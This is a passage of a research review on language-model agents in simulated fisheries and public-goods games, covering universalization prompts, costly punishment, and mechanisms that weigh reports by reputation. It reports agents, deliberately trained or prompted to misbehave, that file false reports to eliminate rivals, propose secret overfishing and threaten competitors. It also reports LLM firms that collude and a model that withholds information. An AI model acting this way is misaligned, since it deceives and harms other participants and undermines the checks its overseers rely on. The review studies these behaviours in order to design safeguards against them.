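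The tests that ask for the threshold directly are more informative, because two models with opposite results on them both improved with GovSim's sentence. In the fishery version, Llama-3-70B calculated the threshold (the safe catch per agent) in every problem when told that everyone harvests equally and in 76% of problems without that assumption, but it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time. Claude-3 Haiku found the threshold in 9% of problems with the assumption and 3% without it, and never chose a sustainable catch. GovSim's sentence extended both models' fisheries from one month to twelve. It gave Haiku a number it could rarely calculate. Llama could calculate the number but apparently did not do so unprompted, which fits the researchers' view that the sentence draws attention to consequences the model would otherwise overlook.

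In the pasture version of the test, the sentence did nothing to save Llama-3-70B's pasture, even though the model found the threshold in 97% of the problems under the equal-harvest assumption. The wording may partly explain this, since the pasture sentence awkwardly combines a number of flocks with "10 hectares of grass", though GPT-4o and Qwen-110B had no trouble with it.

A better experiment would separate the number from the principle by comparing four groups:

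- one receives no extra sentence;
- one learns only that 10 tons is a fifth of what the lake can spare this month;
- one is told to consider what would happen if all five agents took the amount it has in mind, but gets no number;
- one receives both the number and the question.

If the number alone works as well as the number and question together, the question adds nothing. If the question alone works, the agents must be doing the reasoning themselves. A fifth group could receive a false number, such as 15 tons. Agents that imagined everyone taking 15 tons would see that only 25 would remain, which would double to 50, while agents that copied the number would overfish. The runs should exclude discussion, because otherwise one agent could do the arithmetic and tell the rest.

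*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) later reran GovSim with recent small open models, including Phi-4 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The universalization sentence improved results again, but most of the improvement came from the numerical instructions rather than the principle. Among prompts based on other kinds of social reasoning, those with explicit numbers also consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sustained the resource, which contradicts the claim that only the largest models can.

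The other study suggests that newer models depend less on being given an explicit limit. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced most of the original results, then tried universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction and a "veil of ignorance", the philosophical device of choosing as if one did not know one's own position in the group. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. Models trained for reasoning also did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

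### What Curvo's reproduction adds

Curvo tested eight of the original models and four new ones, in the fishery only, with three runs per model both with and without the universalization sentence. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the new DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake either way. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B lasted one or two months without the sentence and all twelve with it. Mistral-7B went from 1 month to 6.7, and Qwen2.5-7B from 1 to 7.7. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B gained only a month, and two Llama-2 models still collapsed immediately. (The paper's text reverses the results of the two Qwen models, but its table is clear.)

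Both original claims that the study examined, about model size and about the sentence, therefore held. Survival times are safer evidence than catches, because some of the reported catches are impossible. Llama-2-7B agents reportedly caught an average of 30 tons each in one month, although the lake held only 20 tons per agent.

The added sentence, which gives a number, took GPT-4o-mini's agents from the worst possible outcome to the best. Without it, they emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each. With it, they caught 120 tons each over the year and shared the fish equally.

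Curvo then changed the language and the story. These runs test how far results depend on presentation, not universalization, because they used the standard prompt. Curvo translated the instructions into Japanese, hypothesizing that the language might evoke a more collectivist culture. DeepSeek-V3 still preserved the lake for twelve months, GPT-4o lasted eleven, and GPT-4o-mini collapsed in the first month, as it had in English. Curvo concludes that the language made no significant difference. The survival results support this, but DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 tons per agent to 86. The results include no measure of variation, so the drop could be due to chance.

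Changing the story had a much larger effect. In the inverse scenario, five housemates must spend time and resources removing trash before it makes their house uninhabitable. The arithmetic is meant to mirror the fishery's, but eight of eleven models succeeded in every run. These included Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake immediately. Of the other three, Llama-2-7B averaged 11 months, Mistral-7B averaged 8, and Qwen2.5-0.5B failed immediately. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, an idea that never came up in the fishery.

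Curvo attributes the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to go further to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler possible explanation is that weak models tend to name large amounts whatever the task, which would empty the lake in one scenario and get the house cleaned in the other. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a model that passes in one scenario may not have understood the arithmetic that both scenarios share.

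### Finding the share without being told

The Theory of Scene prompt shows that a model can do well without being given a number. Yuan and colleagues designed it for groups of identical agents that cannot talk. They start from the idea that such agents gain little from predicting one another, because an agent that asks what its copies will do only repeats its own reasoning.

Theory of Scene asks about the situation instead. Before acting, each agent completes four steps:

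1. It describes what it can observe.
2. It decides whether the situation already assigns each agent a separate part of the work, or whether their claims overlap. In GovSim they overlap, because the labels A0 to A4 identify the agents without reserving any fish for them.
3. It decides what the task demands of the group. Some tasks need everyone at once and some need agents to take turns. A fishery is a third type, in which whatever one agent takes is lost to the others, so the group should divide it.
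4. It works out a division for the whole group and takes its own part.

The instructions to ask "what if everyone did this?" do not mention fish or state a safe catch. The researchers used the same wording for a cooking game and for a game about selecting targets. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B agents received these instructions, the fishery lasted an average of 99% of the twelve rounds, the pasture 72% and the river 84.5%. The groups collected 550, 254 and 397 units respectively, out of a possible 600. With the next-best prompt, which tells an agent to reject any choice that rests on an arbitrary convention, the resources lasted 84%, 50% and 44% of the rounds, although the groups collected slightly more from the pasture.

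Across the three scenarios, removing the middle step about overlapping claims cut survival from 85% of the rounds to 58%, and removing the middle step about the task cut it to 68%. Yuan and colleagues report that without the step about overlapping claims, agents divided the entire pool instead of the amount the group could safely harvest. Five agents dividing a full lake this way would take 20 tons each and empty it.

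The researchers also gave both steps to agents that then predicted what the others would do and chose their best response. Those groups lasted only 39% of the rounds. Knowing that the fish should be shared was evidently not enough when agents went back to considering their own gain. This resembles the contrast between the Nash and Kantian questions, although agents using Theory of Scene consider what division would be sensible, not what would happen if everyone acted alike.

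The main GovSim comparison used only one model and did not include the original universalization sentence, so it is unknown which of the two prompts would help that model more.

### Which agents the prompt binds

In most of these experiments, all five agents are copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. The reasoning that leads one copy to take 12 tons will probably lead the others to do the same, so "if everyone does this" is close to a prediction, and even a selfish agent has a reason to consider it.

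*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them and recorded how often they cooperated. Most switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4-mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all with more similar partners. Being a copy does not guarantee that an agent will draw the Kantian conclusion, and there is even less reason to expect it from a group of different models.

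An agent that never receives the universalization sentence can still learn the safe catch from the others. Curvo tested this by mixing models, again without giving any of them the sentence. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month but then accepted their proposal of 10 tons each, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in only one of three runs, and with three or four it collapsed almost at once. Advice after the first harvest can correct overfishing by one agent but not by a majority. Whether the advice worked also depended on which model gave it, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

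All this assumes that the agent wants the lake to last. An agent with GovSim's standard goal of long-run income has a selfish reason to heed the warning, but an agent indifferent to the lake's future has no such reason.

The warning describes what happens if *everyone* exceeds the stated amount, so even an agent that does care can believe it and still take more if the other four keep to that amount. In the model of Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, players who adopt Kantian reasoning receive a "psychic" payoff as large as that from mutual cooperation, whatever the other player does. That payoff may keep them cooperating, but it does not replace what the other player takes.

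Suppose four agents take exactly the amount named in the sentence and the fifth takes 20 tons every month. The lake holds 100, 80, 56 and 32 tons at the start of the first four months, and the fourth harvest empties it. Because the program recalculates the safe share as the stock shrinks, the four restrained agents take 10, 8, 5 and 3 tons each, rounded down. They finish with 26 tons each, and the fifth finishes with 80. If all five had taken 20 tons in the first month, each would have finished with 20, so restraint gave the four only 6 more tons each and gave the agent that ignored the warning 60 more.

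## Will agents pay to punish free riders?

An agent that ignores the universalization warning can finish with three times the catch of those that heed it, because nothing in GovSim penalizes an agent for overuse. Peer punishment adds a penalty by letting an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's, usually by a larger amount. Agents that expect to be punished for overuse have a selfish reason to take less.

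Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, though, while everyone benefits when it works. An agent therefore does best by following the rules and leaving punishment to others, which economists call second-order free riding. If every agent does this, nobody punishes and the original free riders carry on. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014), a theoretical study of cooperation, compares a sanctioning system to a forest or a pasture, since people can exploit it without helping to maintain it.

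### How SanctSim works

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models will pay to punish free riders. Their simulation, SanctSim, is a public goods game in which seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds without talking to each other. Each round has three steps.

1. Each agent joins one of two groups. Members of the sanctioning group can reward and punish one another, while members of the sanction-free group cannot.
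2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to pay into its group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and splits it equally among the group's members.
3. Members of the sanctioning group see what the others paid in and can spend tokens from a second allowance of 20. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token. A token spent on punishment takes away three.

An agent's payoff for the round is the sum of two parts:

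- from the fund: 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (group's total contributions) ÷ (number of members)
- from sanctions: 20 − tokens spent + rewards received − 3 × punishments received

The reported payoffs show that both groups must have received the second allowance, although the paper describes it as going only to the sanctioning group. Restricting it to that group would make joining worth 20 tokens even to an agent with no interest in enforcement. Agents running on o1-mini, for example, averaged 39.8 tokens a round although they joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time and contributed little. If only that group had received the allowance, they could have averaged no more than about 29.

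If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute 20 tokens each, each gets 32 back and keeps the second allowance of 20, for a total of 52. If none of them contributes, each has 40. But a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it. If six agents contribute all 20 tokens and the seventh contributes nothing, the six finish with 47.4 tokens each and the free rider with 67.4, 15.4 more than if it had contributed.

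Six punishment tokens, one from each contributor, cut the free rider's payoff to 49.4, less than it would have earned by contributing. If one of the six keeps its token, the free rider finishes with 52.4, and free riding is again slightly more profitable than contributing. The agent that kept its token has 47.4, while the five that punished have 46.4 each.

Punishing can still benefit a selfish agent later, because a free rider that starts contributing everything adds 4.6 tokens a round to each other member's payoff, including members that never punished. SanctSim also shuffles the agents' labels every round, so an agent cannot recognise a past free rider or build a reputation for punishing.

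### What people did in the same game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted SanctSim from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. In the original, 84 people played 30 rounds in populations of twelve, with the same payoffs as SanctSim. Only 37% chose the sanctioning group in the first round, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 93% were choosing it, and they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the sanction-free group.

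People punished more than they rewarded, at a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Each punishment token a person received was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in their next contribution, while rewards had no clear effect. By the last round, people hardly needed to punish. Members of the sanctioning group earned 51.4 tokens in that round, close to the 51.6 that the formulas give for the same contributions without punishment.

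The result has held up well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The results from five laboratories met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group still contributed far more, but its higher earnings could have been due to chance.

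### What the models did

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared four ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which they ran once each because of cost. The table counts a decision as free riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding decisions | Mean payoff per round |
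|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
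| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The human figures are not quite comparable with the models' figures, which cover all agents and all rounds. The human average of 18.3 tokens is for the sanctioning group alone, which leaves out the people who were free riding in the other group, and the 92.9% is for the last round only.

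All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model, and their agents always contributed more than 5 tokens. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed more than GPT-4o's but earned almost 7 fewer tokens per round. They also earned less than the agents of three of the five reasoning models.

Punishment probably explains much of that gap. A reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Comparing contributions with earnings therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the agents punished. GPT-4o's agents earned almost exactly what their contributions should have produced, so they punished almost nobody. The shortfall corresponds to about 1.9 punishment tokens per agent per round for GPT-4o-mini and about 2.6 for o3-mini at high effort. Those o3-mini agents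 earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

The same estimate for Llama is about one token per agent per round, in groups where almost everyone contributed generously. Its ratio of 0.06 therefore reflects heavy use of rewards more than an absence of punishment. Tokens assigned to nonexistent agents would produce the same shortfall, so these estimates are approximate. The people in the 2006 experiment punished heavily at first and then barely at all, because the threat was enough, whereas Llama's agents seem to have kept spending tokens on punishment.

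### Four patterns and the reasons behind them

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns by how contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

- The four ordinary models were increasingly cooperative. They reached high contributions and kept them up.
- o1-mini was increasingly defecting. Its agents left the sanctioning group and their contributions fell towards zero.
- o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed, with agents paying in about 10 tokens whatever happened.
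- o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were unstable and swung between cooperation and free riding. This pattern rests on one run of each model.

Agents had to explain every decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 types. When deciding how much to contribute, agents in the increasingly cooperative groups mentioned fostering cooperation in 91.5% of their explanations, while o1-mini agents did so in 28.1%. The o1-mini agents appealed to the Nash equilibrium in 35.9% of their explanations, compared with 3.6% for the cooperative groups. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, and in a single round of this game it means contributing nothing. In another 28.3% of their explanations, the o1-mini agents openly described living off the others' contributions.

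The cooperative agents gave economic reasons for 86% of their contributions, and o1-mini's agents did so for 92%, so a lack of interest in money doesn't explain the cooperation. The agents differed in whether they thought contributing would be profitable. One Llama agent explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the fund's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is false within the round, since each token it contributes brings back less than a quarter of a token. But the agent also mentioned rewards from the others, and it may have been right to expect them. An o1-mini agent in the sanction-free group correctly worked out that contributing nothing would earn it more.

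These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices, but they suggest that ordinary models sometimes cooperated because they didn't notice the dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports this with a harmony game, in which cooperating is also best for the individual. Reasoning models cooperated almost every time in this game, while models without reasoning were worse at telling it apart from a real dilemma.

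### Did the sanctions do anything?

SanctSim cannot show whether punishment made agents contribute more, because every run offered a group with sanctions alongside one without. The closest evidence comes from single runs in which the researchers changed the effect or cost of punishment. When they cut the effect of a punishment token from three tokens to one, Llama's agents contributed 18.8 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 before. When they tripled the cost of punishing, the average was 18.5. If fear of punishment had kept these agents contributing, making punishment much weaker should have lowered their contributions.

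*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) made the missing comparison with older and mostly smaller models, the Qwen 2.5 family from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played a ten-round public goods game with or without a punishment stage, at the same price of one token to remove three. The punishment stage slightly lowered final contributions for all six sizes of Qwen, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. In comparable experiments with people, it raised them by about 12 of 20 tokens.

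One problem was that the agents often punished the wrong players. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, usually as revenge on those who punished them. The models showed no sign of revenge. Punishment received in one round did not predict punishment given in the next, and two of the three models had already singled out high contributors in the first round. Only the largest model tended to punish those who gave little. Teo says the finding about whom the agents punished needs to be replicated, because it changed with the wording of the instructions. The program also recorded a zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so actual punishment may have been higher.

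Agents may also be slow to think of making punishment a rule. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents proposed and voted on their own rules in three games. One was a public goods game in which any player could spend a token to take three from another. No agent proposed that members should pay to punish one another in any of the thirty runs, ten of which were in that game. An automated search for good rules, run outside the game, did find such a rule. Groups under the rules it produced scored 0.472 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. Those rules also required every agent to contribute everything, so the higher score cannot be attributed to punishment alone.

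Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But the rules that agents proposed included a 5% penalty for contributing too little. They may have objected less to penalties than to paying for them. An overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so spending tokens on punishment could get an agent eliminated.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

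Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude more broadly from SanctSim that better reasoning does not improve cooperation and may harm it. Their comparison is weak evidence for harm, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and no two models differed only in whether they reasoned. The closest thing to a controlled test was running o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell at each step, apparently because its agents also punished more.

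*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides better evidence by varying how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o played one round of a four-player public goods game in which it could keep 100 points or contribute them and get 50 back. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it had to reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The reasoning was not entirely neutral, since GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps and in one example ended it with a reminder to protect its self-interest.

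Li and Shirado also compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials each.

| Ordinary and reasoning version | Paid into the fund, ordinary | Paid into the fund, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

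Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance for Claude, the only model tested with reasoning both on and off. DeepSeek-V3 was uncooperative even without extended reasoning, yet in SanctSim it contributed 72% of its tokens and never free rode. A model's cooperativeness in one game is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When a player saw one stranger take points from another, it could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59%. Gemini also punished less with reasoning. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in this game but less when they were the victims themselves.

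Newer studies cast doubt on a general effect of reasoning. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, ran 41 open-weight models, some of them released in 2026, through six games. Reasoning versions came at least as close to the best outcome for the group as ordinary ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found large differences between companies and between models from the same company. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between individual and group, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%.

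Cooperation can also break down without explicit reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with instructions not to reason before choosing. It cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round, no matter how much history it could see. That fits its behaviour in SanctSim, where it contributed about the same whether punishment was strong or weak.

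The other reading, that SanctSim's reasoning models simply followed the standard selfish solution of contributing nothing and punishing nobody, fits o1-mini well but not o3-mini. o1-mini's explanations often cite that solution by name. o3-mini's agents kept contributing about half their tokens at low and medium effort and punished heavily at high effort. o1 was not consistently selfish in Li and Shirado's repeated games either, since it cooperated more when it played alongside GPT-4o. Some uncooperative behaviour also does not serve the agent's interests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes o3 withholding information as a "bargaining chip" in a task where it would have lost nothing by sharing it.

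The most likely explanation combines the two. Extra reasoning makes a model more likely to work out that contributing costs it money, and what it does next depends on how its developer trained it. In a single round of a public goods game, that cost is a reason not to contribute. In a fishery, further reasoning can instead lead an agent to catch less, because overfishing also reduces its own future catches. That would fit van Erven and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did better in GovSim.

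### What changes when there is a stock to protect

In SanctSim, a group can spend several rounds punishing free riders until they cooperate and still earn the full amount afterwards. A fishery may collapse before then, because a fine after the harvest can discourage the next large catch but doesn't replace the fish already taken. SanctSim's agents also can't talk to each other. An agent that loses three tokens learns that someone disapproved, but nobody can tell it how much would have been enough. GovSim's agents could agree on 10 tons each and announce a fine for exceeding it.

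One game in Kumar and colleagues' study is closer to a commons. Ten players, in two groups of five, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 10. The program triples whatever they leave and divides it equally, so a unit is worth 1 to the player that takes it and 0.3 to each player if it stays. In a second version, players can pay one token to remove two from a member of their own group. The ability to punish did not help. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish outcome), the models scored about 0.05 higher with punishment than without it. People in similar experiments took 30% to 60% less when they could punish.

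Even this pool does not regrow, so overuse in one round does not shrink the pool in the next. Decades ago, Ostrom and her colleagues let people who shared a resource fine one another, and researchers have since added paid punishment to a simulated fishery in which language-model agents learn from one another. SanctSim's experiments ended in March 2025, and its table includes no current model.

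## Can a system of reports and penalties survive agents that abuse it?

An agent in SanctSim has to give up some of its own payoff to punish a free rider, so each agent has a reason to leave punishment to the others. A reporting system lets agents report the violations they see without that sacrifice, and a central mechanism, such as a program or a separate language model, decides whether to impose a penalty. Human societies divide the work between witnesses and courts in a similar way. But if agents lose nothing by reporting, they can also file false reports to get rid of competitors.

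Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how much damage false reports do and which mechanisms limit it. Only one of their three simulations, a fishery adapted from GovSim, has a stock that agents can deplete. In the second, agents advertise products on social media, and in the third, they compete to write the chatbot answer that simulated users prefer.

### The fishery and its bad agents

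Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that starts full, with 3,000 fish. A run has up to 15 rounds, and the first is for talking only. In each later round, every agent names a catch of up to 100 fish. Agents can also send messages, and they see the size of the stock and what everyone caught in the previous round. The run ends early if the stock falls below 100 fish or if fewer than two agents remain.

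The fish regrow more slowly than in GovSim. If R fish remain after a harvest, the lake gains 0.3 × R × (1 − R/3,000). Growth peaks at 225 fish, when 1,500 remain, so the group cannot take more than 225 per round indefinitely. That is about 56 per agent in a group of four and 11 in a group of twenty. Twenty agents that each take the maximum of 100 empty the lake in the second harvest, while four agents empty it in the thirteenth.

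The agents receive five rules adapted from the fisheries code of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Among other things, the rules require sustainable fishing, caution when the effects are unclear and honest reporting of catches. They set no catch limit, so a language model has to judge who broke them. To evaluate the runs, Ye and Steinhardt had GPT-5-mini read each agent's actions and written reasoning. They compared its verdicts on 480 fishery agents with those of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4. The two agreed on about 82% of the agents, but GPT-5-mini missed roughly a quarter of the violators that GPT-5.4 found.

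Half of the agents in each run were bad, and Ye and Steinhardt produced them in two ways. They trained some on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved fishing or reporting. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

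The other bad agents had no extra training and were given one of three prompts. One told the agent to win at all costs. Another added a hint that removing competitors would help, and the most explicit told the agent to remove competitors by inventing reasons to report them. The good agents in these runs were prompted to follow the rules and report violations. All agents in the main experiments ran on versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, with eight repetitions of each setting.

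### When every report leads to removal

The simplest mechanism removes every agent that anyone reports, and a removed agent earns nothing more. In the social media and chatbot simulations, bad agents with the unrelated training filed mostly false reports, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, agents with the same training reported mostly truthfully, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B.

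They attribute it to selfish agents' incentives. An advertiser benefits when any competitor, honest or not, is removed, because they all want the same users. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catches, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report it.

This explains why agents in the fishery benefit from true reports, but not why they would avoid false ones. Removing a restrained competitor also leaves more fish for the rest. Two agents could take the maximum of 100 every round and the stock would settle at about 2,200 fish, so a selfish agent that had worked this out would want all but one of the others gone. A simpler explanation may be that catches are published, so every agent can see who took the most fish and true accusations are easy to find. On social media, agents see only the most popular posts and must judge whether the claims are deceptive.

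Although the trained agents' reports were truthful, a few of the agents still sent private messages proposing secret overfishing or threatening to report a competitor.

The prompt to win at all costs was much more destructive. Although it does not mention reporting, agents given it filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the trained agents did. Within three rounds they had removed most players from the fishery, before overfishing had time to matter. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that trained agents adapt their reports to the situation, while prompted agents abuse the system indiscriminately because of their instructions.

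The prompt's wording supports this. It describes the environment as "a zero-sum arena", which is wrong for a fishery, and predicts that all the other agents "will be eliminated". But the trained and prompted agents also ran on different versions of Qwen, and only the prompted ones used the version that reasons at length before answering. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the model.

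### Checking reports and remembering liars

The second mechanism, Checked, has a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, examine each report. The checker reads the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reason given for the report, but not the agent's private reasoning. If it finds a clear violation, the mechanism removes the accused. But every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round.

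Backfire, the third mechanism, removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This stops repeated lying, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake or whose correct report the checker wrongly rejects.

RepVote, the fourth, gives each agent a reputation that determines how much its reports count:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. Once that score reaches 2/3, the mechanism runs a check, resets the score, and updates the reputation of everyone who contributed to it. One report from an agent with a clean record is therefore enough to trigger a check, while an agent with a poor record has to repeat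 its accusation or find others who support it.

A liar can get around RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones, since two true reports make up for one false one. One remedy is to count each false report k times:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f)

The fifth mechanism, EscRepVote, makes each further false report cost more. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on, which gives:

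reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f × (f + 1) / 2)

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. Suppose an agent has filed 4 valid and 2 false reports:

- With equal weights, its reputation is 6/9, or 0.67.
- With asymmetric weights, where each false report counts three times, it is 6/13, or 0.46.
- With escalating weights, it is 6/16, or 0.375.

With equal weights, the agent returns to its starting reputation even though a third of its reports were false, and a single report from it can still trigger a check. With either of the other formulas, a single report from it is not enough.

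The differences grow as agents file more reports. An agent that files 30 reports can include 10 false ones without its reputation ever dropping below 2/3 under equal weights, but only 4 under asymmetric weights and 2 under escalating weights. Ye and Steinhardt also prove that, under escalating weights, an agent's reputation falls towards zero if it keeps lying in a fixed share of its reports, however small that share is.

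This severity also affects honest agents. After two mistakes, an agent needs 18 confirmed reports to return to 2/3. Each confirmed report removes its target, and even the largest group contains only 19 other agents, so full recovery is practically impossible.

Only the penalty for false reports escalates. An agent that breaks the fishing rules loses its place after one confirmed violation, whereas penalties in long-lasting human commons usually start small and rise for repeat offenders.

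### Results in the fishery

Ye and Steinhardt measure how well each mechanism distinguishes violators from compliant agents. They plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed, round by round, then divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. For example, a mechanism scores 3 if it removes both groups at steady rates and ends with 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents gone.

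| Mechanism | Trained on unrelated bad data | Told to win at all costs | Hint to remove competitors | Told to file false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (remove anyone reported) | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked (check first) | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire (also remove false reporters) | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote (weight by reputation) | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
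| EscRepVote (escalating cost of false reports) | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Even the naive mechanism did well against the trained agents, because most reports were true. It did slightly worse than chance against prompted agents, and checking alone helped little. Ye and Steinhardt report that checking improved the score in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad agent, but in the fishery it made no difference when agents had explicit instructions to lie.

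EscRepVote came first or second in every column, and in 11 of the 12 combinations across the three simulations. Backfire did better against agents that had a hint or instructions to abuse the reports, because each rejected report removed a liar. But Backfire was riskier. Against trained agents in the chatbot simulation, it scored 0.72, the lowest result in the study.

The scores come without confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt also ran EscRepVote four times at each of four values of k. Against trained agents in the fishery, the score ranged from 4.38 to 8.93, with no consistent trend as k increased. That range is wider than the gap between RepVote and EscRepVote in the first column, so RepVote's apparent lead there is weak evidence that it performs better.

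Reputation was also meant to reduce checking by filtering out reports from known liars. It often did so in the other simulations. In the fishery, however, RepVote spent more on checking than Checked did in all four conditions, and EscRepVote spent more than Checked in three.

The score measures which agents are removed, not whether the fish survive, and the study does not compare how long the stock lasted under the five mechanisms. A mechanism that wrongly removed all but two agents would still protect the lake, because two agents cannot exhaust it even at the maximum catch. Even if a mechanism identified violators accurately, it could act too late, because twenty greedy agents can exhaust the lake in two harvests. Removal also does not put back the fish already taken, whereas a penalty that returned the excess catch would.

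The score does not show how many violators a mechanism catches either. A mechanism that removes 3% of violators and 1% of compliant agents also scores 3, although it would leave nearly all the overfishing in place.

### Penalties without reports

In a fishery with published catches, an enforcer could act on the catches and would not need reports. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this kind of enforcement in a simulated market where two language-model agents act as firms and choose how much of several goods to produce. Without enforcement, the firms often divided the market between them instead of competing. The researchers added a system that checked public market data for signs of this and imposed penalties from a published set of rules. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. A written ban in the agents'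 instructions did not reliably reduce collusion.

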